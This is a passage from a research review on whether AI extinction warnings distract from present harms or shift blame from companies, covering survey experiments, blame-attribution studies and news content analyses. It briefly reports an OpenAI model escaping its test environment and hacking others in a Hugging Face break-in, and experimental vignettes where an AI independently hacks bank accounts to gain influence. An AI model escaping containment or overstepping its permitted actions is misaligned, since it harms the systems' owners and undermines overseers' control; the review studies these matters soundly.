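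It is not clear why the two studies' results differ. Study 2 included British participants, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas people in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might have mattered, or Study 2's result may have been a fluke.

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is stronger than their results section, where they report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The data support little more than Hoes's more careful statement in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

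### What the ratings leave out

Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about equally serious if they happened. Gilardi described this as people being "much more worried" about present risks, but judgments of capability, likelihood and impact are not quite the same as worry. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the study, objects to that reading. People may have judged extinction to be less likely, which is sensible when present harms are already happening.

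According to the post, the results also show that extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If so, this would be a serious problem for the distraction claim, because a newspaper that drops an extinction story will probably run something else, possibly a story about biased hiring software. Readers of stories about immediate harms are therefore a more realistic comparison than people who read nothing. But only one of the increases in the table remains statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests, so it is safer to say that concern about present harms did not fall than that it grew.

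Participants also saw only five headlines, on one occasion. Someone who has followed news about runaway AI for three years might respond differently, and the competition between issues that Zhu measured developed over weeks. One reader of the blog post suggested that the result may hold only for people with a superficial interest in the subject, since people firmly in one camp often dismiss the other. This seems plausible and could matter a good deal for policy, because committed people write the briefings and run the campaigns. Another reader pointed out that the finding does not cover the reverse case, in which news about present harms makes people less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate risks, so their data could address this, but they do not discuss it in the article.

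The researchers also measured outcomes more directly relevant to politics. Their list of 19 outcomes includes rankings of the harms, the importance of other social issues, willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and support for AI policies. The article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. The data are public, so other researchers can check whether people who had read about extinction were less willing to sign. Nothing on the list directly measures how much scrutiny participants think AI companies deserve, although some of the policy questions may touch on it. A participant could have kept caring about discrimination while losing interest in who had built the discriminating software, and these ratings would not have shown the change.

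The blog post also quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who responded to the study by admitting he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the study was not the reason. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from distraction among the advocacy groups that influence policy. He thought the second kind had not happened either, because the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate. His view of the advocacy groups is a judgement about political events, which a survey of headline readers cannot confirm.

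*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

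### Do warnings change anything else?

Other researchers have found that warnings raise concern about catastrophe, though the effect varies a lot with the audience and the measure used. *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's account of a small pilot, reports that after about three minutes of reading, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Participants reported their own change of mind right after reading material meant to persuade them, and some probably answered out of politeness.

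AI experts were much harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts read short texts on AI safety. The best received was an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The experts' concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they agreed more strongly that it should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and an audience with an initial average estimate of about 50% is quite different from the general public. Results like these show that warning people about a danger can sometimes make them more afraid of it, which critics of extinction talk have not disputed.

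A change in belief may not lead to a change in behaviour. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, researchers told some of 993 parents that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. The parents had started out thinking that the tools helped. Those who got the information came to believe, on average, that the tools did long-run damage. Their demand for the tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose. If parents can still want a product after changing their minds about its harm to their own children, it would be rash to infer what people will do about discrimination from how they rate it.

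Good news about AI may reduce support for regulation more than frightening news does. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. The study covered only environmental effects and was not designed to compare optimism with fear of extinction. Still, positive messages would seem to be a more direct way for a company to lower public demand for rules than frightening people.

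### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners have run their own tests, mostly to find out which messages prompt people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, considering which would make them sign a petition or contact a representative.

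Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. AI-assisted weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people, so the moderate score for that theme suggests that the public is not indifferent to catastrophe. People may instead be unmoved by the more abstract talk of extinction.

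Asking people to pick the most compelling of four messages can't show whether one message weakens another, because the scoring counts every choice of one against the other three. The results can help campaigners choose a message, but they can't show that reading about extinction would make people care less about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't count petitions signed or letters sent. They attribute the low scores to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty relating to unfamiliar dangers, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that people respond to AI this way.

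Trippenbach and Scala also have an interest in the answer, since they work for the Seismic Foundation and argue in the paper for mobilising the public. They take the danger of extinction seriously but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They hope that outrage over chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help against catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might get no further than parental controls. If campaigners followed this advice, people who fear extinction would be drawing attention to present harms, which is roughly the opposite of what the distraction claim would lead us to expect.

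Extinction also came last in a larger trial, which a technology entrepreneur describes in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements and wrote a funding proposal titled *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, ran the preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about a harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are presumably relative, since the highest is exactly 100, so the 14 probably does not mean that 14% of people would act.

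Which message ranks first depends heavily on which messages are tested. The environment came first in the British test but was not one of the six themes in the American one. Jobs came first in the American test and did only moderately well in the British one. Extinction did badly in both, which makes that result more believable than any claim about the best message.

By the end, more than a quarter of the British participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention. But the entrepreneur does not break the signatures down by what people had read. Comparing the extinction group with the others would show whether reading about extinction reduced people's willingness to act or just failed to increase it.

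Both sides can use these tests to support their case. If extinction stories leave most people unmoved, they are unlikely to displace stronger worries about work and family. But a critic can reply that newspapers and campaign groups are then wasting limited space on them, and that the harm is the loss of stories about jobs and children that could have run instead. This argument is better than the claim that extinction stories make people worry less about other harms, but message tests cannot settle it.

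After the Hugging Face break-in, the consultancy Engagious tested a message that combined present harms with rogue AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. Engagious' preferred narrative in favour of safety rules begins with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophe. Engagious found this compelling to men and women of both ideologies. Focus groups are weak evidence, and the overall reaction doesn't show whether the rogue model strengthened the opening complaints or merely didn't weaken them. Even so, listeners apparently had no trouble following a message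 that covered both.

### Making people choose

When applied to policy, the distraction claim is about trade-offs, which participants in most of these studies could avoid. They could rate their concern about discrimination and extinction nine out of ten each, but a regulator with one spare inspector has to choose which problem to assign her to.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the period from 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while 21.6% chose "dangerous capabilities". No risk was chosen by even a third of the experts, and the leading ones include both current abuses and possible disasters.

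The same study shows why severity ratings can't replace asking people to choose their top concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth in severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the full list. But the study didn't show the experts different texts beforehand, so their choices don't show whether hearing about one risk makes people drop another from their top concerns.

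Surveys of the public have mostly tested other trade-offs. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, generally made people choose between a policy and the strongest objection to it, not between kinds of harm. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, is more relevant. Participants thought that preventing human extinction deserved much more of society's resources than it gets. But the question was about extinction in general, and people can want to spend more on preventing it without wanting to spend less on enforcing discrimination law.

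Researchers could test for distraction directly by showing some people the extinction headlines, others a story about the Hugging Face agents, and a control group neither. Everyone would then divide 100 imaginary inspectors between hiring software, deepfakes, chatbots used by children and systems that might escape control. If readers of the extinction headlines assigned fewer inspectors to hiring software than the control group did, the headlines would have distracted them in the sense the policy version needs, even if both groups rated discrimination as equally serious. None of the experiments above reports a result of this kind. Adding a fifth option, inspectors who investigate how AI companies treat their staff and handle known dangers, would extend the test to company misconduct.

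## Experiments on describing AI as an agent and blaming the company

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about AI, but people can stay just as concerned and still blame the wrong party when it causes harm. Evidence on whether concern about rogue AI shifts blame away from companies has to come from other experiments, in which people read about a harm and then judge how far the AI, its developer and others are at fault.

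*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) opens with a case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center left almost all of its resident physicians off the priority list for COVID-19 vaccines, although they were working on the front lines. Only seven of more than 1,300 got doses, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" and held signs saying "We don't trust them", which could have meant the algorithms or the leaders.

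A chant like that doesn't show that the leaders escaped blame, because people can blame both a machine and the organisation behind it. When they blame both, the organisation gains nothing. If the blame version is right, people will blame the machine instead of the organisation.

### Splitting 100% of the blame

The clearest sign that a company might benefit comes from one of Joo's experiments, with 101 people. They all read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. For one group it was simply "the AI" or "the algorithm". For the other it was Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", who had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties:

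| Party | AI without a personality | AI with a personality |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| The programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The company's share was about six points lower when the AI had a personality, but this result is statistically fragile. Joo reports a p-value of .045 from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about .09. Joo had predicted that somebody would benefit when people blamed the AI, but had not specified who. However, an earlier study in the same paper had suggested it would be the company. In that study, 180 people judged cases based on real incidents, and those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility and the company a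 smaller one.

The management team was also part of the company. The two shares add up to 60.5% for the plain AI and 53.3% for Tony, so participants still put most of the responsibility on the firm.

A bigger problem is that the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any increase for the AI had to reduce somebody else's share. A participant who decided that Tony deserved some blame, but thought exactly as badly of everyone else as before, would still have had to lower at least one other party's share. The measure again built in the zero-sum assumption, much as the "most important problem" question in Zhu's polls made issues compete.

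In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people read about an unfair vaccine queue like Stanford's, an AI that censored important news, or both. They then rated how much each party was at fault on separate scales from 1 (not at all) to 7. Some participants also learned personal details about the AI, which in the vaccine story was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. These participants blamed the AI more than the others did (3.03 against 2.36), but they also blamed the company slightly more (6.04 against 5.63), along with the programmers and the government. Only the difference for the AI was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign that giving the AI a personality reduced blame for the company.

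Converting the same ratings into shares of a fixed total can reverse a finding. If we count "not at all" as zero and convert the average ratings into shares of all the blame, the company's share falls from 31.3% to 30.7% when the AI has a personality, even though the company's average rating rises. Someone who saw only the shares would think the company was blamed slightly less.

Joo suspects that the choice of measure explains the conflicting results and advises caution in interpreting them. Joo cites Dong and Bocian, who found similar inconsistencies between the two kinds of measure. But the two experiments differed in other ways too. The story about the videos explicitly described the roles of the company and the programmer, while the vaccine and censorship stories presented only the AI as an actor. One questionnaire also asked about responsibility and the other about fault. To isolate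 the effect of the measure, a researcher would have to randomly assign the two questionnaires to people who had read the same story.

Dividing a fixed total is sometimes realistic. If two defendants must share a $10 million damages bill, whatever one avoids paying falls on the other. But readers deciding whether they still trust a company don't have to divide a fixed total, and neither does a regulator deciding whether to investigate it.

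### An AI that chooses to break the law

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about a user named Henry Brown and an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100. In the first study, with 50 people, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose hacking on its own. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45.

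Carro and Lagnado then ran several further studies of about 160 people each, changing who had chosen what and who else was involved. These are the average blame ratings from three of them:

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack (Study 2) | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack (Study 2) | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI set its own goal and chose to hack (Study 2) | 49 | 73 | not in story |
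| User ordered the hack, developer had ignored a known danger (Study 4) | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chose to hack, developer had not tested it properly (Study 4) | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI chose to hack, story described its two components (Study 5) | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool that acts) | not in story |

The first two rows support part of the blame version. People blamed Brown far less when the AI had chosen the crime, even though they did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. That seems reasonable, since asking for money is different from ordering a robbery.

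Making the AI still more independent had almost no further effect on the ratings. In the third row, Brown had only mentioned to the AI that he wanted to fund a political campaign. The AI worked out that money would increase its own influence and tried to get it. This AI resembles the rogue AI described in the literature on extinction risk. If a more rogue AI made a better excuse, Brown's blame should have dropped again.

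It is also strange that someone who had asked the AI for nothing still got 49 out of 100. Perhaps people hesitate to give a very low score to anyone a questionnaire presents as a suspect. If so, the differences between ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves.

Participants blamed humans more than machines for the same decision. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked Brown for money and he chose to hack the bank. Participants gave him an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made that choice.

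In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 Americans read about an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot using a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater on a farm. When local people fell seriously ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company for doing the same thing. When the robot had known about the pollution, participants even blamed it less if people fell ill than if rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt.

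Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, companies would find it hardest to shift blame onto their software after the worst accidents. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because each participant judged only one party and nobody rated the farming company whose fields the robot managed. The difference between the harmful and harmless outcomes was also only just significant (p = .047).

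### Putting the company's conduct in the story

In their first three studies, Carro and Lagnado neither mentioned a developer nor asked about one, so participants had no way to blame the firm that made the AI. Study 4 added a developer. In one version, the AI chose on its own initiative to hack the bank, and investigators found that the developer had not properly tested the AI's security. Experts in the story said proper tests could have anticipated the failure. Participants still blamed the developer most (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36).

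In the other version, Brown ordered the hack. The developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks, and had released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. The developer's blame was 78, not significantly different from the 82 it received when the AI chose the crime. This is the paper's most direct evidence on the blame version of the distraction claim, and it counts against that version. But the test isn't clean, because the developer's conduct changed along with the AI's. Knowingly releasing a dangerous product seems worse than failing to test one, so the malicious user may have kept the developer's rating lower than it would otherwise have been when Brown ordered the hack.

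Carro and Lagnado also compared these results with those from Study 2, where the story had no developer. When the AI chose to hack, Brown's blame rating was significantly lower with a developer in the story (36) than without one (50). The AI's rating did not differ significantly (68 with a developer, 74 without). They conclude that adding a human party changes only how people judge the other humans.

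The data don't really support so firm a conclusion. When Carro and Lagnado tested whether the developer's presence affected Brown's blame differently from the AI's, they found no significant difference. They also recruited the two groups separately, and the average age was 38 in one and 46 in the other. The stories also differed. In Study 4, Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which should have made him look worse.

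Study 5 makes the conclusion harder to accept, because it lowered Brown's blame without adding any humans. Participants learned that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate tool, which carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, Brown's blame was 28, compared with 50 in Study 2. Age is a less likely explanation for the difference, because although the participants were again older on average and may have been more forgiving of a careless request, they were not more forgiving when Brown ordered the hack. Carro and Lagnado think that people spread responsibility across the components. If they are right, a technical account of how an AI agent works could reduce a person's blame without explicitly excusing anyone. Study 5 didn't include a developer, so it doesn't show whether a developer's blame would also fall.

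Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, also found that people blame the humans behind an AI more when there is evidence of wrongdoing. Across three studies, 1,153 participants read about an AI that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. The AI gave no reason, an ordinary reason such as a lack of experience, or a discriminatory reason such as the applicant being a woman. On average, the discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer and for the firm or hospital using the system, but not for the AI that gave it.

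In two of the studies, the patient either received medication or died without proper care. Participants blamed all three parties more when the patient died, and the increase was largest for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people consider what each party controls. Developers control how a system reaches its decisions, while a hospital controls whether to rely on it for emergency patients.

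The company in Joo's video story was quite unlike these. It had planned and paid for the AI while "complying with relevant government policies", so participants had no particular misconduct to hold against it. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's study had either skipped proper tests or ignored their results. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a company benefits most from a humanlike AI when people know of nothing the company did wrong.

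### Builders and users

Describing an AI as an agent may affect companies that build it differently from those that only use it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined this question after Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500 in 2018. The auction house said the picture was "not the product of a human mind", but the Paris collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it. Obvious received all the money, although it had apparently produced the picture by lightly adapting code written by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer.

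In one experiment, some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, while others read about an AI artist that acted as an agent. The story ended with either a successful sale or a fine for breaking copyright law. Participants who read about the agent held the human artist less responsible and the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible. They also gave the artist a smaller share of the award or fine and the technologist a larger one. The effect was similar whether the outcome was good or bad.

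Describing the AI as an agent thus made participants rate the artist as less responsible and the technologist as more responsible. This goes against a worry that Epstein and colleagues had set out to examine, that treating AI as human relieves everyone involved of responsibility. The artist's rating fell even though participants could have raised the technologist's without lowering it, so Joo's fixed total can't be the only reason people shift blame. Participants still held the artist more responsible than any other human in both conditions.

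Epstein and colleagues changed both the wording and what the AI did in the story, and they acknowledge that either could explain the results. But research on self-driving cars has found a similar pattern. Lima and colleagues cite a study in which people held the user more responsible when a car was only partly automated, and the developer more responsible when it was fully autonomous. Joo cites other studies that link a car's perceived autonomy to more blame for manufacturers and governments.

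These findings have opposite implications for a company that both builds and runs an AI, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. Talk of a rogue agent might have made OpenAI look less guilty as the operator but more guilty as the builder. An employer that buys its hiring software from another company is only the operator. If it says that the algorithm made the decision, and people respond as they did in the art experiment, they will blame the employer less and the software's maker more. The blame version of the argument may therefore matter more for ordinary uses of AI, which cause many of the present harms, than for the spectacular incidents people usually cite to support it.

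### Blaming the machine as well

The blame version of the distraction argument assumes that blaming an AI makes people blame its developer less. Lima and colleagues could check this because they had asked participants to explain their ratings. They grouped the explanations into categories and compared them with the ratings of 993 people. Participants who said the machine was at fault rated its blame about 1.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than other participants did. They also blamed the developer 0.3 points more, and blamed the firm or hospital about the same amount. Participants who rejected the idea of blaming a machine tended, if anything, to blame the developer slightly less.

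This result is correlational. Some people may be more inclined to blame everyone, and others may see the AI and its developer as more or less the same thing. There is also slight evidence in the other direction. In the two hospital studies, participants who explained their rating of the AI without mentioning any humans blamed the hospital slightly less than those who did, and in one of the studies they also blamed the developer slightly less. They may have been forgetting about the humans more than shifting blame, but a company would benefit either way.

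Lima and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem more independent by telling some participants that it had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had and had no clear effect on blame. People's ideas about whether a machine can act for itself may be too settled for one sentence to change. Joo got a larger response by giving the AI a name and hobbies, but participants still rated the mind of the named AI, Tony, at only 2.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.14 for the nameless AI. A headline saying that an AI "went rogue" is closer in length to the sentence about explicit rules than to Joo's character sketches, but it is much more dramatic.

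### From invented cases to news stories

One of Carro and Lagnado's stories uses the word "rogue": a "rogue AI system" tells Brown to hack the bank. But they didn't show anyone the same story without the word, so its effect is unknown. Joo tested giving AI a name and hobbies, and Epstein and colleagues compared describing AI as a tool with describing it as an artist. Neither comparison closely resembles an editor's choice between "AI agent hacks company" and "Company's safeguards fail".

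All five papers use invented or fictionalised scenarios, usually a few paragraphs long, with the facts already settled. Carro and Lagnado's stories begin with "Investigations confirmed". News readers often get the company's account first and the rest later. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the June alarm five weeks after it had announced the Hugging Face break-in. None of these experiments shows whether people notice such late information or revise their first judgment because of it.

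Most of the experiments used invented or unnamed companies, although one of Joo's stories named Google Photos. Many people have firm opinions about OpenAI or Google, and those who distrust a company may treat its talk of a rogue AI as an excuse and blame the company more. Participants also had nothing at stake when they rated an imaginary firm, and a high rating doesn't show that someone would cancel a subscription or support a new law.

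The researchers recruited their participants through Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar service. Joo points out that people who use these services are probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. Most of the studies are also old for research on AI. Joo collected data in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Epstein and colleagues published in 2020. People who now use AI agents at work may find it easier to picture one acting on its own, or they may better understand how much depends on the people who set it up.

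Even with these limits, the experiments suggest that the effect critics fear may depend on what people know about a company's conduct and how they are asked to assign blame. The effect appeared for a company when participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame and knew of no misconduct. When Carro and Lagnado told people that a developer had been careless, and let them blame each party as much as they liked, the developer did not escape blame when its AI acted on its own. So a news story that calls an AI rogue but also reports that staff ignored an alarm may do little to shield the company from blame. If the story omits the alarm, readers have much less reason to blame the company, even if the story never calls the AI rogue.

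## What the news emphasises and what the public worries about

Experiments can show how people react when a story leaves out a company's mistakes, but not how often newspapers print such stories. To find out, researchers use content analysis, sorting a large sample of news items into categories and counting them. The largest counts suggest that runaway AI did not dominate the news, at least up to October 2024, although critics of extinction talk often assume it does. The counts show much less about coverage of company misconduct, mainly because their categories leave most of it out.

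### Counting headlines

For *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) searched a database of British newspapers for headlines about AI and chatbots between 1 January and 30 May 2023, and kept 671. After reading them, they settled on six themes and tried to fit each headline into one. The largest theme was "Impending Danger", with 37% of the headlines, followed by headlines that explained the technology (26%). Only 13% were about AI doing something useful.

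The 37% covers more than extinction talk. The theme includes a Daily Mail headline, "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", as well as one in The Independent about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Most critics count lost jobs among the harms that extinction talk is said to hide, so the theme combines concerns that the distraction claim treats as competing. Hoes and Gilardi nevertheless cite the study to support the statement that alarmist coverage often matches existential risk themes. The sample also ends on the day the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so it misses most of the coverage that critics had in mind.

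Two readers might classify the same headline differently, so researchers often have two people code the items separately and then measure how far they agree. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Roe and Perkins give no such figure, and they acknowledge that their own interpretation may have introduced bias. Their "negative capabilities" theme leaves room for this, because they define it in one place as unethical or criminal uses of AI and in another as mistakes AI has already made. The headline "Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam" fits only the second definition.

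Even a perfect count of headlines wouldn't show how many people read them or how they reacted. One story on a popular home page can reach more people than fifty little-read ones, and a reader may laugh at a headline that a coder classified as being about danger. Editors also write headlines to attract attention, which sometimes makes them less faithful to the article.

### From product news to danger

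Before ChatGPT, researchers more often complained that AI coverage was too flattering. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about industry announcements, initiatives and new products, including running shoes and sex robots. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best way to solve the problem it was meant to address.

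Roe and Perkins say the 2018 study found sensational coverage of existential threats, but none of the six key findings in the press release mentions such threats. If most of the coverage was product news, stories about a company's misconduct competed for space mainly with the company's own announcements. Those announcements would also distract from misconduct, even if nobody feared extinction.

The tone of AI news coverage changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch. Media attention rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and writers associated AI more closely with danger.

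The researchers used software that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes and who plays which part in it. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the situation is a warning and the artists are the speakers. This gives more information than counting alarming words. But the increase in talk of danger could have come from stories about forged pictures or lost work, so it doesn't show on its own that extinction was coming to dominate the coverage.

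### How much of the news was about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted existential risk separately. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk:

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
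|---|---|---|
| Societal | lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | overreliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

Most of the 42,853 AI articles in the sample reported no harm of any kind. Among those that did, about 25% mentioned economic risks and 13.0% mentioned discrimination, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk. Existential risk came up in roughly 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the full sample.

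The shares add up to more than 100% because an article that covered several kinds of risk, such as extinction and biased software, counted towards each category. So even when extinction did appear, it didn't necessarily displace coverage of other risks.

These figures depend on a language model's reading of the articles. Two of the researchers first coded 1,060 short descriptions of harm by hand, with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the same descriptions and put about 15% in plainly wrong categories. The researchers kept only the categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the human coders had found. If the model missed 30% of the existential cases and wrongly added none, their true share would be about 10%, which is higher than the published figure but still far from dominating the news.

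A bigger problem with using the study against the distraction claim is that 7% is an average over 34 months. Extinction could have displaced other subjects for a few weeks in mid-2023 and then almost disappeared. The study also counts a front-page story the same as a brief item deep inside a website. And the sample ends almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show what newspapers emphasised in the summer of 2026.

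The results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used the same news database and the same months but a different list of risks. In the United States, 20.0% of articles reporting harms fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category covers chatbots with easily broken safeguards as well as machines that wipe out humanity, so the figure does not show that one article in five was about runaway AI.

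Left-leaning American outlets tended to report the first kind of problem, and right-leaning outlets the second. This roughly matches the 27-country study, where existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

Coverage of present harms also differs by political leaning. In the category "discrimination and toxicity", Allaham and colleagues found left-leaning outlets reporting on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a facial recognition error that led to the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant. Right-leaning outlets reported on Google's Gemini picturing America's founding fathers as people of colour, and on chatbots they considered biased against conservatives. The category made up a larger share of articles in right-leaning outlets (36.1%) than in left-leaning ones (24.9%). The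 two sides would probably disagree about which of these examples were harms.

### Company misconduct is mostly missing from the counts

The definition of harm in both studies excludes much of what critics want newspapers to cover. Allaham and colleagues looked for an "effect, consequence, or outcome of an AI system". Biased software fits this definition, but a company that stops employees from reporting dangers to a regulator doesn't, because their silence results from a contract and not from an AI system. When the researchers checked a sample of articles for the six-country study, they noted one that reported a harm but didn't meet their definition because no AI system had directly caused it.

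The 27-country study began with categories for "structure and power" and "AI governance", which might have captured some stories about corporate conduct. GPT-4o was bad at recognising stories about structure and power, and the published results include neither category. So we can use the study to compare coverage of extinction with coverage of discrimination, but not with coverage of companies' behaviour.

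Ryazanov and colleagues studied only sentences that mentioned AI by name. They would have included a sentence saying that an AI agent had broken into a computer, but might have missed a following sentence that said only that staff had ignored an alarm. To test the blame version of the argument, researchers would need to read whole articles about an incident and record whether each one covered decisions by staff or managers, the safeguards in place, and who was held accountable for them.

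Each study also misses part of the press. Ryazanov and colleagues chose popular sites to learn what the general public reads, but left out subscription sites, including The New York Times, because retrieving paywalled articles was technically difficult and raised legal and ethical problems. Allaham and colleagues retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. Free sites are a sensible place to study public worry but a poorer guide to what legislators and their advisers read, which matters more for the policy version.

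### Who gets quoted

In the 2018 British study, a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, this was six times as many as relied on government sources and nearly twice as many as relied on academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* examined news mentions of the most cited AI researchers in Britain and the United States, and found that the mentions were concentrated on very few of them. Ryazanov and colleagues, summarising this line of research, write that ten scholars took up 70% of the media space in both countries.

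Reporting could also be concentrated. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in another study they describe, which covered four British and American outlets over 11 years.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) looked at AI coverage in The New York Times from January to March 2024. People working in the commercial technology industry made up 67% of those quoted, and civil society organisations provided 3.5% of the people mentioned. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", while industry insiders elsewhere were called "AI experts". Barakat doesn't say how many articles she analysed, and her suggestion that other newspapers probably do the same is untested.

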